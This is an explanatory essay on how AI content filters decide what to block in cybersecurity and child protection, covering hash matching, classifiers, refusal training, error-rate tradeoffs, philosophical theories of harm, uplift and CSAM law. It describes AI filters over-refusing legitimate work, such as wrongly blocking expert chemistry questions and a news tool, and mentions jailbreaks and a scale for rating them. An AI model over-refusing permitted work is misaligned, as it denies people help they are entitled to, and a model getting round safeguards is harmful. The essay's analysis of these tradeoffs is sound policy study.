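# Defining harm and deciding what AI content filters block in cybersecurity and child protection

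## How a filter decides what to block

An AI content filter is an automated system that stops, replaces or reroutes material on its way into or out of an AI model or an online service. Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run filters on users' requests, their uploaded images and the models' answers. Social media and file-hosting platforms run them on whatever people post. A filter's blocking boundary is the line between what it lets through and what it stops in practice. This boundary can differ from the written policy, which states what to block and what to allow.

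In cybersecurity and child protection, a filter that blocks too little may help a criminal break into a network or leave images of child abuse in circulation, while one that blocks too much gets in the way of people who defend networks and children looking for help. People disagree about who should decide what to block, and about whether a system should learn the boundary from data or follow a written definition. Much of that disagreement depends on how filters work. Most large services combine three mechanisms: matching files against known material, scoring new content, and training the model itself to refuse.

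### Matching files against known material

Hash matching finds copies of files that somebody has already examined. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file to serve as its fingerprint. A service computes a hash for each upload, compares it with a database of hashes of prohibited files, and blocks the upload if one matches. In child protection, the prohibited files are child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual depictions of children that the law forbids, though the exact definition varies by country. Specialist bodies such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children maintain the databases, so a platform can look for known images without holding any of them.

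A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little, so it can still match a picture that has been resized or saved in a new file format. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example. A program turns a picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into a five-by-five grid and averages the colour within each square. A square brighter than the average of all the squares gets a 1 and a darker one gets a 0. The 25 digits in a row form the hash, which in this example is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

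To compare two hashes, the service needs a measure of distance. A simple one is the share of digits on which they differ. Suppose someone brightens a corner of the picture and one square flips from 0 to 1: the distance between the old hash and the new one is 1/25, or 0.04. The service declares a match whenever

d(h₁, h₂) ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses. At ε = 0.1 the program forgives two changed squares but not three. A larger ε catches more edited copies, and also more unrelated pictures. Real systems use longer hashes but face the same choice, and Ofcom knew of no perceptual hash function that avoids both errors.

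A hash records an image's pattern of light and dark, not its subject. In Ofcom's example, near-identical photographs of two different hamburgers may match, but very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009 to detect CSAM, also "does not interpret an image", according to *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* by the Technology Coalition, an industry body. The Coalition adds that many companies have people review the matches.

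The important human judgement in hash matching happens when someone looks at the original file and adds it to the database. Mistakes at that point are hard to find because outsiders often cannot lawfully possess the files and so cannot audit the list. Hash matching also cannot identify new images, including those an AI model has just generated, because the database has nothing to match them against.

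### Scoring new content

Classifiers cover the material that nobody has reviewed. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of content is to belong to a category the filter should block. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks whatever scores above it. OpenAI offers developers a free one, which returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories. The definitions in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) already contain policy choices. The "sexual" category leaves out sex education, for instance, and self-harm takes up three categories: content that promotes or depicts it, statements by someone who is doing it or intends to, and encouragement or instructions. (Developers train classifiers on labelled examples, so whoever supplies the labels also shapes the boundary.)

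*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that scores the user's prompt, then keeps scoring as the model generates its answer, a few word fragments at a time, so that the service can cut the answer off midway. The classifier processes the answer together with the prompt because some answers look harmless without the question. Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so the system puts a small one in front of it. In one version, the small classifier passed roughly 10% of traffic to the larger one, and only the larger one could block. A false alarm at the first stage therefore led only to a second check.

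The researchers set the blocking threshold so that the filter would refuse no more ordinary traffic than they were willing to accept, which was 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. The approach carries over to cybersecurity and child protection, but the rates do not, because these classifiers guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm, in which small, fast classifiers pick out content on the topic and a slower reasoning model reviews it against a policy.

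Image generators need filtering at more stages. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, classifiers screen the text of the request, any images the user supplies, and then the finished picture before the user sees it.

Filters for CSAM use classifiers alongside hash matching. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), ChatGPT checks uploads against hashes of known material and uses a classifier from the child safety organisation Thorn to detect material that may be new. Social media platforms can do the same at the point of upload. A classifier's score is only an estimate, so human reviewers often check the flagged material. Google offers platforms one tool that matches known abusive video and another that classifies unseen images, and presents both as a way to help reviewers see the most likely abuse first.

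### Training the model to refuse

A developer can also train the chat model itself to decline certain requests. The operator then has no score to inspect or threshold to adjust, and changing what the model declines takes more training or new instructions. A social media platform has no real equivalent, because people write the posts.

Older refusal training taught a model to help fully or decline outright, depending on what the user seemed to want. That works badly when the user's intent is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a holiday show, working on a school project or building a bomb. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to training that judges the safety of the answer instead of guessing the user's intent, so the model can give a general explanation without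 the dangerous detail. Anthropic has a similar aim for conversations about self-harm. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that it worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, so that the model would respond with some nuance and not simply refuse.

One mechanism can also trigger another. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can steer the answer by adding instructions to the model's system prompt (standing text that the user does not write). It stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases. When a user uploads a picture and asks about it, a hash check and an image classifier may screen the upload, another classifier may screen the question, the model's training may shape the reply, and a further classifier may check the reply as it appears. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card also describes automated checks for unsafe patterns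 across several conversations. The user may be unable to tell which of these caused a refusal.

### Over-blocking and misses

A filter over-blocks when it stops content it should have allowed (a false positive), and misses when it lets harmful content through (a false negative). Companies accept that both happen. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* tells customers that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

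For a given classifier, setting the threshold to miss less harmful content means wrongly blocking more harmless content, and vice versa. The technology writer Mike Loukides points out that the only way to guarantee that nothing dangerous gets through is to reject everything, and the only way to avoid all wrongful blocks is to let everything through. Between those extremes, the results depend heavily on how rare harmful content is.

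If a service handles 1,000,000 messages and 0.1% are harmful, there are 1,000 harmful messages and 999,000 harmless ones. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones makes 950 correct blocks and 9,990 wrong ones, so about 9% of its blocks are right. If the operator requires a higher score before blocking, the filter might catch 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would then make 800 correct blocks and 999 wrong ones, so about 44% of its blocks would be right.

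| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages blocked | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful messages missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocks that are right | about 9% | about 44% |

Moderation staff call the bottom row precision, and the share of harmful content that the filter catches recall; the glossary of TSPA, their professional association, defines both. If p is the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, then

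precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

If p were 10% instead of 0.1%, about 91% of the original filter's flags would be correct. A first stage that uses little compute helps partly because harmful content makes up a larger share of what it passes to the second stage.

In the table, the stricter threshold produces 150 more misses and 8,991 fewer wrongful blocks, or about 60 fewer people wrongly blocked for each extra miss. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss and a wrongful block each cause, which these counts don't measure. A developer who fears that a miss could cause severe harm may prefer the original threshold and deliberately block some probably harmless content as a safety margin.

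A better classifier can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. In November 2026, OpenAI released a new CSAM image classifier to vetted organisations. OpenAI estimated from its own evaluation on user uploads that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct.

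Average error rates also don't show who is most affected. The first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) paper reported wrongful flags on 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of questions from an expert-level one, so specialists were mostly the ones affected. Larger classifiers reduced the problem. Misses can be just as uneven. In the detailed error rates OpenAI published for its CSAM classifier, the main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcomed the publication of these rates as a rare step, because organisations can use such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers.

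### Why the two fields differ

Much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning useful for both attack and defence. The same code that exploits a flaw can prove to the software's maker that the flaw is real or let a thief in. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* split blocked requests into "prohibited use", such as writing ransomware, which has little or no defensive purpose, and "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which defenders also do.

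A topic label cannot separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, because the same topic can contain both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available safety classifier, makes this point about cyber abuse and self-harm. Loukides ran into the problem with a Claude-based tool that only gathered technology news. A cyber filter blocked it, apparently because the tool's description of one news site, which Claude had written, contained the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Claude also made this diagnosis, so it may be wrong. Defenders differ from attackers mostly in who they are and whose permission they have, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

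Child protection involves two separate tasks. One is stopping child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal for everyone. A good purpose changes very little. OpenAI notes that US law forbids even developers from testing their own safeguards with simulated CSAM. The difficulty is recognising the material, especially when it is new.

The other task is keeping some lawful material, such as pornography or graphic violence, away from minors. OpenAI's rules have a separate prohibition on exposing minors to such material. The same scene may be acceptable for an adult but not for a ten-year-old, so a filter can't decide whether to block it by analyzing the content alone. The service also needs age assurance, a method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a child.

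Three cases show where these difficulties bite:

- **An engineer** wants code proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw in her own product. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page acknowledges that Claude may block this sort of work, and offers verified access, meaning looser filtering for people whose identity and work the company has checked.
- **A 15-year-old** asks how people recover from self-harm. The question shares its vocabulary with all three of OpenAI's self-harm categories and belongs in none of them. Of the three, the classifier did worst on self-harm instructions in OpenAI's own test, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.83 for intent and 0.84 for the general category, although rarer categories tend to score lower on this measure.
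- **A parent** photographs a small child's body to show a doctor. The picture is new, so a hash database should contain no match for it, but a classifier may still score it as abuse. The facts that make it innocent are outside the frame.

There are four main options for who should decide such cases. Lawmakers could set the boundary in statute and leave regulators to enforce it. Developers could set it themselves, cautiously, since they run the systems and see how people misuse them. A system could learn the boundary from many people's judgements about examples. Or users could choose their own settings, with parents choosing for their children and organisations for their staff.

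## What counts as harm

People who decide what a filter blocks want to prevent harm, but philosophers disagree about what harm is, and their disagreement affects which of a filter's mistakes count as harmful. A company that wrongly refuses to help a security engineer may seem to do her no harm, because it only fails to do her a favour. A model that gives an attacker something he could have found elsewhere may seem harmless too. If both views were right, many wrongful blocks and many failures to block would be harmless.

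### Harm, wrong and offence

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may coerce an adult, through law or public opinion, only "to prevent harm to others". Others may argue with an adult for his own good, but they may not force him. Mill made an exception for children, who "must be protected against their own actions as well as against external injury".

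Mill thought that only some harms justify interference. Someone who wins a job in open competition causes the other applicants a loss, but in his view society should step in only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. He also thought that people can harm others by doing nothing, but that society should hold them answerable for it only in exceptional cases. Under this distinction between acting and failing to act, a chat model that writes ransomware is acting, whereas a platform that leaves a stranger's post online is failing to prevent harm.

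The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a more exact definition in *Harm to Others*. A person has an interest in something if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it fares, and a harm is a setback to an interest. Feinberg notes that an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but harm in the usual legal sense requires someone to "invade" an interest, which only human beings can do. For criminal law, he counted only wrongful setbacks. A rival who wins over your customers with a better product, for example, harms you without wronging you. An intruder who enters a company's network, looks around and changes nothing has wronged the company, even if it is hard to say which of its interests has suffered.

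Feinberg treated offence separately, in *Offense to Others*. Disgust, shame and shock are unpleasant but usually less serious than harm, so he allowed the law to act against them only under strict conditions. *Feinberg on Offense*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, lists several: the behaviour must violate someone's rights, the offence must be serious and of a kind that everybody dislikes, and punishments should be about as light as a parking ticket. Mill was more wary. He saw no parity between a person's feeling for his own opinion and another person's offence at it, although he accepted bans on public indecency. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, worries that regulating offence can teach people to take offence more easily.

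Content causes offence only if someone who sees it would rather not have. A gory picture in a public feed can offend thousands of people, but in a private chat with an adult who asked for it, there is no unwilling audience. The case for blocking it there has to rest on harm, or on the claim that some things are wrong even when they harm nobody.

### Worse off than otherwise

If harm is a setback, it has to be measured against some baseline. The most common choice is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) says that an event is harmful overall if you are better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. The account handles ordinary theft well. If somebody steals half of your lottery winnings, you are still rich, but the theft harms you because you have less than you would have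 had.

Non-comparative accounts define harm without reference to how the person would otherwise have fared. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. Seana Shiffrin ties harm to conditions that conflict sharply with what a person wills. She also objects that the comparative account can't explain why our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them. Child abuse fits a non-comparative account easily, because we can see the harm without working out how the child's life would otherwise have gone. Much cybercrime fits poorly, since a thief who takes a small share of a large bank's money, for example, may leave nobody in pain or in any other condition that is bad in itself.

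The comparative account has two well-known problems. One is preemption, where something else would have brought about the same result. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had been alive. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

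Defenders of the account have replied in several ways. Hanna distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm (harm in some respect) and argues that preemption does not refute a theory of overall harm alone. In *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme argues that the mistake is judging every act by the same criterion, and revises the account to give priority to the alternatives relevant to the question at hand.

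The other problem is that the account seems to count failures to benefit people as harms. In another of Bradley's cases, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so Batman seems to have harmed him by changing his mind. Bradley finds this implausible, but Hanna accepts it. He argues that the Joker surely harms Robin a little, and does so only by getting Batman to change his mind, so the change of mind must be harmful too. This need not mean that Batman did anything wrong. Hanna suspects that people resist the conclusion because they are more willing to call an act harmful when they disapprove of it.

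The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, held that you can harm someone by failing in a duty to them, because they are then worse off than they *should* be, even if they are no worse off than before. On this view, whether a refusal does harm would depend on what the person refusing owes the person refused.

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley concluded that moral theory should stop using the concept of harm. Principles such as Mill's rely heavily on the concept, so a theory of harm has to meet demanding standards, starting with getting clear cases right. The comparative account fails on preemption and on failures to benefit, and Bradley found no rival that does better. He called the concept a "Frankensteinian jumble". Philosophers have kept looking for a workable account; Rabenberg, in *Harm* (2015), agrees that several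 existing accounts fail but makes a modest case for another. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* proposes a replacement for both the comparative account and its causal rival.

People who write content rules have already run into Bradley's problem. A draft of the UK's Online Safety Bill defined "legal but harmful" content for adults so broadly that critics thought it gave platforms too much discretion, and the government dropped those provisions. Macdonald and Vaughan (2023), in *Moderating Borderline Content While Respecting Fundamental Values*, concluded that no short definition could be clear, precise and flexible while covering everything from eating disorders to hate content. They proposed a list of content types, each with its own definition, and an independently overseen process for adding more. This is good advice for drafting a written policy, but somebody still needs a view about harm to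 decide what goes on the list.

### Two formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula that a machine could use. With a finite number of possible outcomes, the harm done by an action is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yā = y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y′ that might have happened instead.

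- **a, x and y** are the action somebody took, the circumstances, and the outcome that followed.
- **ā** is the default action, which serves as the point of comparison. It might be giving no treatment, or following the usual medical guidelines.
- **P(Yā = y′ | a, x, y)** is the probability that the default action would have led to y′, given what did happen.
- **U** measures how good a result is for the person affected.
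- **max{0, …}** keeps only the cases in which the default would have turned out better, so that benefits in other cases can't cancel them.

The paper illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer treatment 1.

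The formula explains why. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so the harm is 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so the harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 2 offsets this harm by preventing death in 40% of patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1. A cautious decision-maker can then maximise U − λh, where λ is the extra weight given to harm, and will choose treatment 1 whenever λ is above zero.

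Outcome statistics alone can't reveal this difference, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient untreated. Finding it requires a causal model of how treatments produce outcomes. More generally, Richens and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any system whose goal depends only on observed circumstances, actions and outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions under some changes in conditions, even if it is retrained. The proof covers systems that choose actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a classifier that only scores text. But it is a reason to doubt that a filter trained on examples of good and bad outcomes will keep avoiding harm when attackers' options change.

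Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from causation instead. On their definition, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than a default level of wellbeing.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Under their test, an event causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the event, but some other facts may be held as they really were. In the Batman case, the cannonball did not kill him because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death, and if the default is being alive, it harmed him.

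The default also explains why going without the golf clubs does not harm Robin. He had no particular reason to expect any, so not getting them does not put him below the default. It would if he were Batman's caddy and had received a new set every season. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

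The two definitions differ mainly in their defaults. Richens and colleagues compare an action with a default *action*, while Beckers and colleagues compare an outcome with a default *level of wellbeing*. Beckers and colleagues object that under Richens and colleagues' definition, anyone who performs the default action does no harm. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them does not harm the patient, even if the drug causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. Richens and colleagues reply that when we ask whether the drug harmed the patient, the natural comparison is with no treatment.

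In their own counterexample, an officer watches one of his soldiers drowning. Two enemy snipers are also watching. One will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other if he does not. He stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, yet on the causal definition the officer harmed him. This is because the test lets us hold fixed that the first sniper never fired, and then imagine a rescue that in reality could not have succeeded.

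Neither team offers a general rule for choosing the default. Some philosophers take this as a sign that there is no correct default. Alastair Norcross argues that an act is only better or worse than particular alternatives and that, strictly speaking, no act harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) defends the standard account against him. Somebody still has to choose a default for a filter, and the choice affects which errors look serious.

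### Judging risk before harm happens

A filter has to act before any harm occurs, so whether to block something depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Mill accepted that "a definite risk of damage" could justify interference. But he warned that governments can abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because almost any legitimate activity can fairly be described as making some crime easier.

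Mill's example was the sale of poisons, which are dual use. He thought a ban would be right if people bought poison only to commit murder, but in practice it would also stop people who buy it for innocent purposes. He rejected a rule that every buyer must have a doctor's certificate, since this would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He preferred a warning label and a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, address and stated purpose. These measures would hardly inconvenience honest buyers but would make misuse hard to hide.

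A modern equivalent would be to answer the engineer's request for exploit code and keep a record tied to her account. The record works only if the police can later find the person who made the request. Mill's poisoner had to give a shopkeeper his name, perhaps in front of a witness, but an attacker can use a stolen account from another country.

A little arithmetic shows where the theories of harm enter. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the expected harm from answering it if it is, and C the cost of refusing it if it is not. Answering has an expected cost of p·H and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C, so a filter should block when

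p > C / (C + H)

If helping an attacker is 99 times as bad as turning away an honest user, the filter should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful.

Either wrongful refusals can be harmful or failures to benefit the user must count for something. Otherwise C is zero and the filter should block everything that carries any risk, which hardly anyone would accept.

In the formula from Richens and colleagues, what counts as harm depends on the default action. If the default is to refuse, every miss is a possible harm and every wrongful block is only a lost benefit, so the extra weight λ applies only to misses. If the default is to answer, λ applies only to wrongful blocks, and answering can never count as harm, even when it helps an attacker. Neither default is right for everything. Richens and colleagues point out that a shop assistant harms a customer by withholding golf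 clubs he has already paid for. Likewise, people who pay for a service and rely on it for lawful work have some claim to an answer, and a refusal can harm them. Nobody has a claim to child sexual abuse material, so refusal is the right default for it.

### Uplift and the Log4Shell flaw

In cybersecurity, harm depends heavily on uplift, a counterfactual measure of how much a system's help adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools.

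Anthropic has a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. One of the scale's four components is how much further a jailbreak takes an attacker than the tools he already has. If it takes him no further, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If somebody had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that led a model to find the same flaw today would provide no uplift, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the rating differs only because, in Anthropic's words, "the baseline moved".

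Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, which are meant to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it better to let Claude find it too, so that defenders can fix it. But its filters are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, regardless of uplift.

The case of Batman's heart attack suggests a worry about measuring harm by uplift. Suppose an attacker uses a model to break into a hospital's computer systems, and would otherwise have used a competitor's model with the same result. The model's uplift is zero, even though it helped him break in.

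The counterfactual measure is mostly the right one for deciding whether to block a request. Blocking would not have protected the hospital, and it would have stopped defenders from finding the flaw. The causal definition seems too strict for this purpose. If we hold fixed the fact that the attacker did not use the competitor's model, the help he received becomes a cause of the break-in. By similar reasoning, a published security bulletin harms people whenever an attacker learns from it instead of from another bulletin. That may matter when assigning blame afterwards, but it is a poor guide to what a filter should block.

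The measure becomes too lenient when several developers use it at once. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting into the hospital's network with ordinary tools, and a 50% chance with either of two AI models. Each developer compares its own model with the other one and finds no uplift. Yet if both blocked the request, the attacker's chances would fall to 30%. A developer could correct for this by also asking what would happen if every comparable model blocked the request. That question is harder to answer, and no single developer can make the others block the request.

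Even if a flaw is easy to find with existing software, a particular attacker may not know about that software or be able to use it. Anthropic's scale partly accounts for this by distinguishing outputs that help experts from those that help only novices, but it ranks help to novices as less serious. Whether that is right depends on how many novices would otherwise have given up.

This reasoning about uplift does not apply to child sexual abuse material. If a photograph of a child's abuse is already on a thousand websites, one more copy may add little to what a determined viewer could find. No platform could defend hosting it on that ground, because everyone who shares it wrongs the child, whatever other people are doing. Uplift is a suitable test only for information that has legitimate uses, since a needless block would interfere with those uses.

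### The engineer, the teenager and the parent

The engineer wants code that exploits a flaw in her own product. If she is who she claims to be, her company owns the product and has consented to the test, so the test does not wrong it, and the result should make its customers safer. Answering her is then harmless on Feinberg's account. But the same code could work against every customer who has not yet installed the fix, and an impostor could send the same request. The decision to answer therefore depends on the risk of misuse and how much the code would help an attacker, rather than on how harm is defined.

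Whether refusing would harm the engineer depends partly on which alternatives one considers. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that swerves into a safety fence, injuring the driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary vehicle and hurt him far more. The manufacturer compares the fence with the collision and concludes that the car did the right thing. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him, and he could have steered clear. A developer that compares blocking exploit code with giving it to everyone may similarly conclude that blocking is better, but the engineer can answer that the developer could have checked who she was.

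**The 15-year-old** asks how people recover from self-harm. Mill's exception for children permits adults to protect them from their own actions, but that doesn't mean refusing to answer protects this one. On the comparative account, whether a refusal does harm depends on what the teenager does next. It may do no harm if they turn to a parent or a helpline, but it leaves them worse off than an answer would have if it leads them to a forum that encourages self-harm. Raz's view explains why it seems wrong to treat the refusal as a mere failure to benefit them, because a service that invites teenagers to confide in it plausibly owes them some care and can harm them by not providing it.

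Mill also gives the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If the bridge is certain to collapse, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If it is only dangerous, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child or unable to think clearly. The example supports stronger intervention for a teenager in danger than for an adult, but it does not support silence, because silence neither warns nor stops the person at risk.

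Suppose a parent photographs a small child's body for a doctor. Taking or sending the picture is not harmful under any of the accounts, because the parent is acting for the child, who may get treatment sooner. The accounts also agree that blocking the picture may harm the child by delaying treatment, and that a false accusation may harm the whole family. A classifier has only the picture to go on. If it assigns a high probability of abuse, blocking may be reasonable on the available evidence and still harm an innocent family. That would be a harm without a wrong, at least if someone corrects the mistake quickly.

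### Sexual images of children who do not exist

A photograph of real abuse has a victim on any plausible account of harm. An AI-generated image may depict a child who never existed, and in that case the most direct argument for banning it, that it harms the child it shows, does not apply. The other arguments for a ban differ in which material they cover.

Some synthetic images have direct victims. When somebody uses an AI model to turn an ordinary photograph of a real girl into a sexual one, that girl is the victim. She may never find out, and then the harm is hard to explain in terms of pain or distress. Feinberg's account explains it better, because she has an interest in nobody using her likeness this way, whether or not she knows. Training a model on photographs of real abuse also exploits the children in them, but this is more an argument against building or keeping the model than against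 any single image it produces. Neither point applies when a model trained without such photographs draws a wholly fictional child.

People who pay for or trade photographs of abuse encourage others to produce more. Synthetic images might replace real photographs and reduce the demand for abuse, or they might attract new viewers and give cover to people who trade in the real thing. This is an empirical question that a theory of harm can't settle. A related argument against realistic images is stronger. When investigators can't tell fakes from photographs, they may spend time looking for children who do not exist while real ones wait for help. This argument hardly applies to cartoons or written stories.

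According to the **normalisation** argument, the material makes sexual interest in children seem acceptable, and so makes abuse more likely. This is the broadest argument, because it covers drawings and stories as well as realistic images. It is also the most speculative, because the harm depends on what some viewers might later do. Mill thought that society should tolerate merely "contingent" injuries for the sake of freedom, but not a definite risk to anyone. A general effect on attitudes looks like a contingent injury unless it has been measured. An adult who shows such images to a child to make abuse seem normal creates a definite risk, and one can object to that use without accepting the broader claim about attitudes.

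Someone may find all of these arguments weak in a given case and still think the material is wrong. *Liberty-Limiting Principles and Justifications for Law*, a set of course notes on Feinberg, lists novels that sexualise children among the possible examples of immorality without harm. According to the notes, Feinberg accepted that such "free floating evils" count for something, but not enough to outweigh personal autonomy and the evils of enforcing morality in private. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg illustrates the evils of such enforcement with laws against homosexuality, which the police could enforce only occasionally and at random, leading to entrapment and blackmail.

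These objections have less force against a filter inside an image generator, because refusing to make a picture does not involve searching anyone's home or putting anyone in prison. The burden on legitimate users, C, is also low, because few people have a legitimate need for realistic sexual images of children, whereas many engineers need exploit code. Since a filter often can't tell whether a realistic image shows a real child, letting synthetic images through would also mean missing real ones. These reasons justify blocking realistic images, even for someone who doubts the market and normalisation arguments. The case for blocking written fiction is weaker. No child appears in it, no investigator will mistake it for a photograph, and a filter that blocks it may also stop novelists and survivors writing about abuse.

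## The case for lawmakers and regulators setting the boundary

A filter can block lawful activity, such as a survivor writing a memoir or an engineer testing her own product, and neither person has any say in the company's rules. People who want lawmakers to set the boundary think restricting speech and work on this scale requires public authority. A company can rewrite its usage policy overnight, while legislators debate a rule in public before passing it, and a court can strike it down.

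In the most plausible version of this position, legislators define what services must block and leave the design of filters to companies, which follow detailed guidance from a regulator. When a filter blocks someone's content, that person is told why and can appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act already works roughly like this for online platforms. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and the user can usually complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body.

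Unlike a developer acting alone, lawmakers can also make every comparable model block the same request, at least within one country, so that an attacker can't simply switch to a competitor's model.

### The legal line around child sexual abuse material

CSAM is the best example for this position, because almost everyone accepts that it should be illegal and courts have explained in public why free speech does not protect it. The US Supreme Court did so in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), a case against a Manhattan bookseller who had sold films of young boys to an undercover police officer. The Court upheld New York's ban on distributing sexual performances by children under 16, which applied even if the material was not legally obscene. It reasoned that making the films required abuse, that circulating them prolonged the harm to the child, and that sales gave producers a motive to abuse more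 children. It thought the material's value "exceedingly modest", since a director who needed such a scene could cast an adult who looked younger.

Most of this reasoning depends on a real child being involved. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a federal ban on images that "appear to be" of a minor. The ban covered computer-generated pictures and could have covered film versions of *Romeo and Juliet* with adult actors. The government argued that such images stimulate abusers' desires and that adults could use them to persuade children to take part. The Court replied that a tendency to encourage crime does not by itself justify banning speech, and that adults can also lure children with sweets and video games.

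The government also argued that fake images would sustain the trade in real ones and make it hard to prove that a child was real. The Court doubted the first claim, reasoning that if the two were truly indistinguishable, few producers would risk prison by abusing children. It rejected the second because the government may not ban lawful speech as a way of reaching unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the answer might change if technology made real abusers impossible to prosecute, a possibility that image generators have made much less hypothetical.

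Congress narrowed the ban in 2003. The federal definition of child pornography now covers three kinds of image:

- images whose production involved a real minor;
- digital images "indistinguishable" from those;
- images altered to show an identifiable minor in a sexual act.

A separate offence covers obscene drawings, cartoons and other pictures, whether or not the child depicted exists. The legal test for obscenity is demanding, and material with serious artistic or scientific value does not meet it. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-generated images at home. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images go ahead, and prosecutors appealed the possession ruling.

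Other countries prohibit more material. English law has covered "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but are not, since the 1990s, and has banned possession of some drawn images since 2009. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse includes "realistic images" of children. A company with one filter for the whole world can follow the strictest of these laws, and for realistic images this blocks very little legitimate use.

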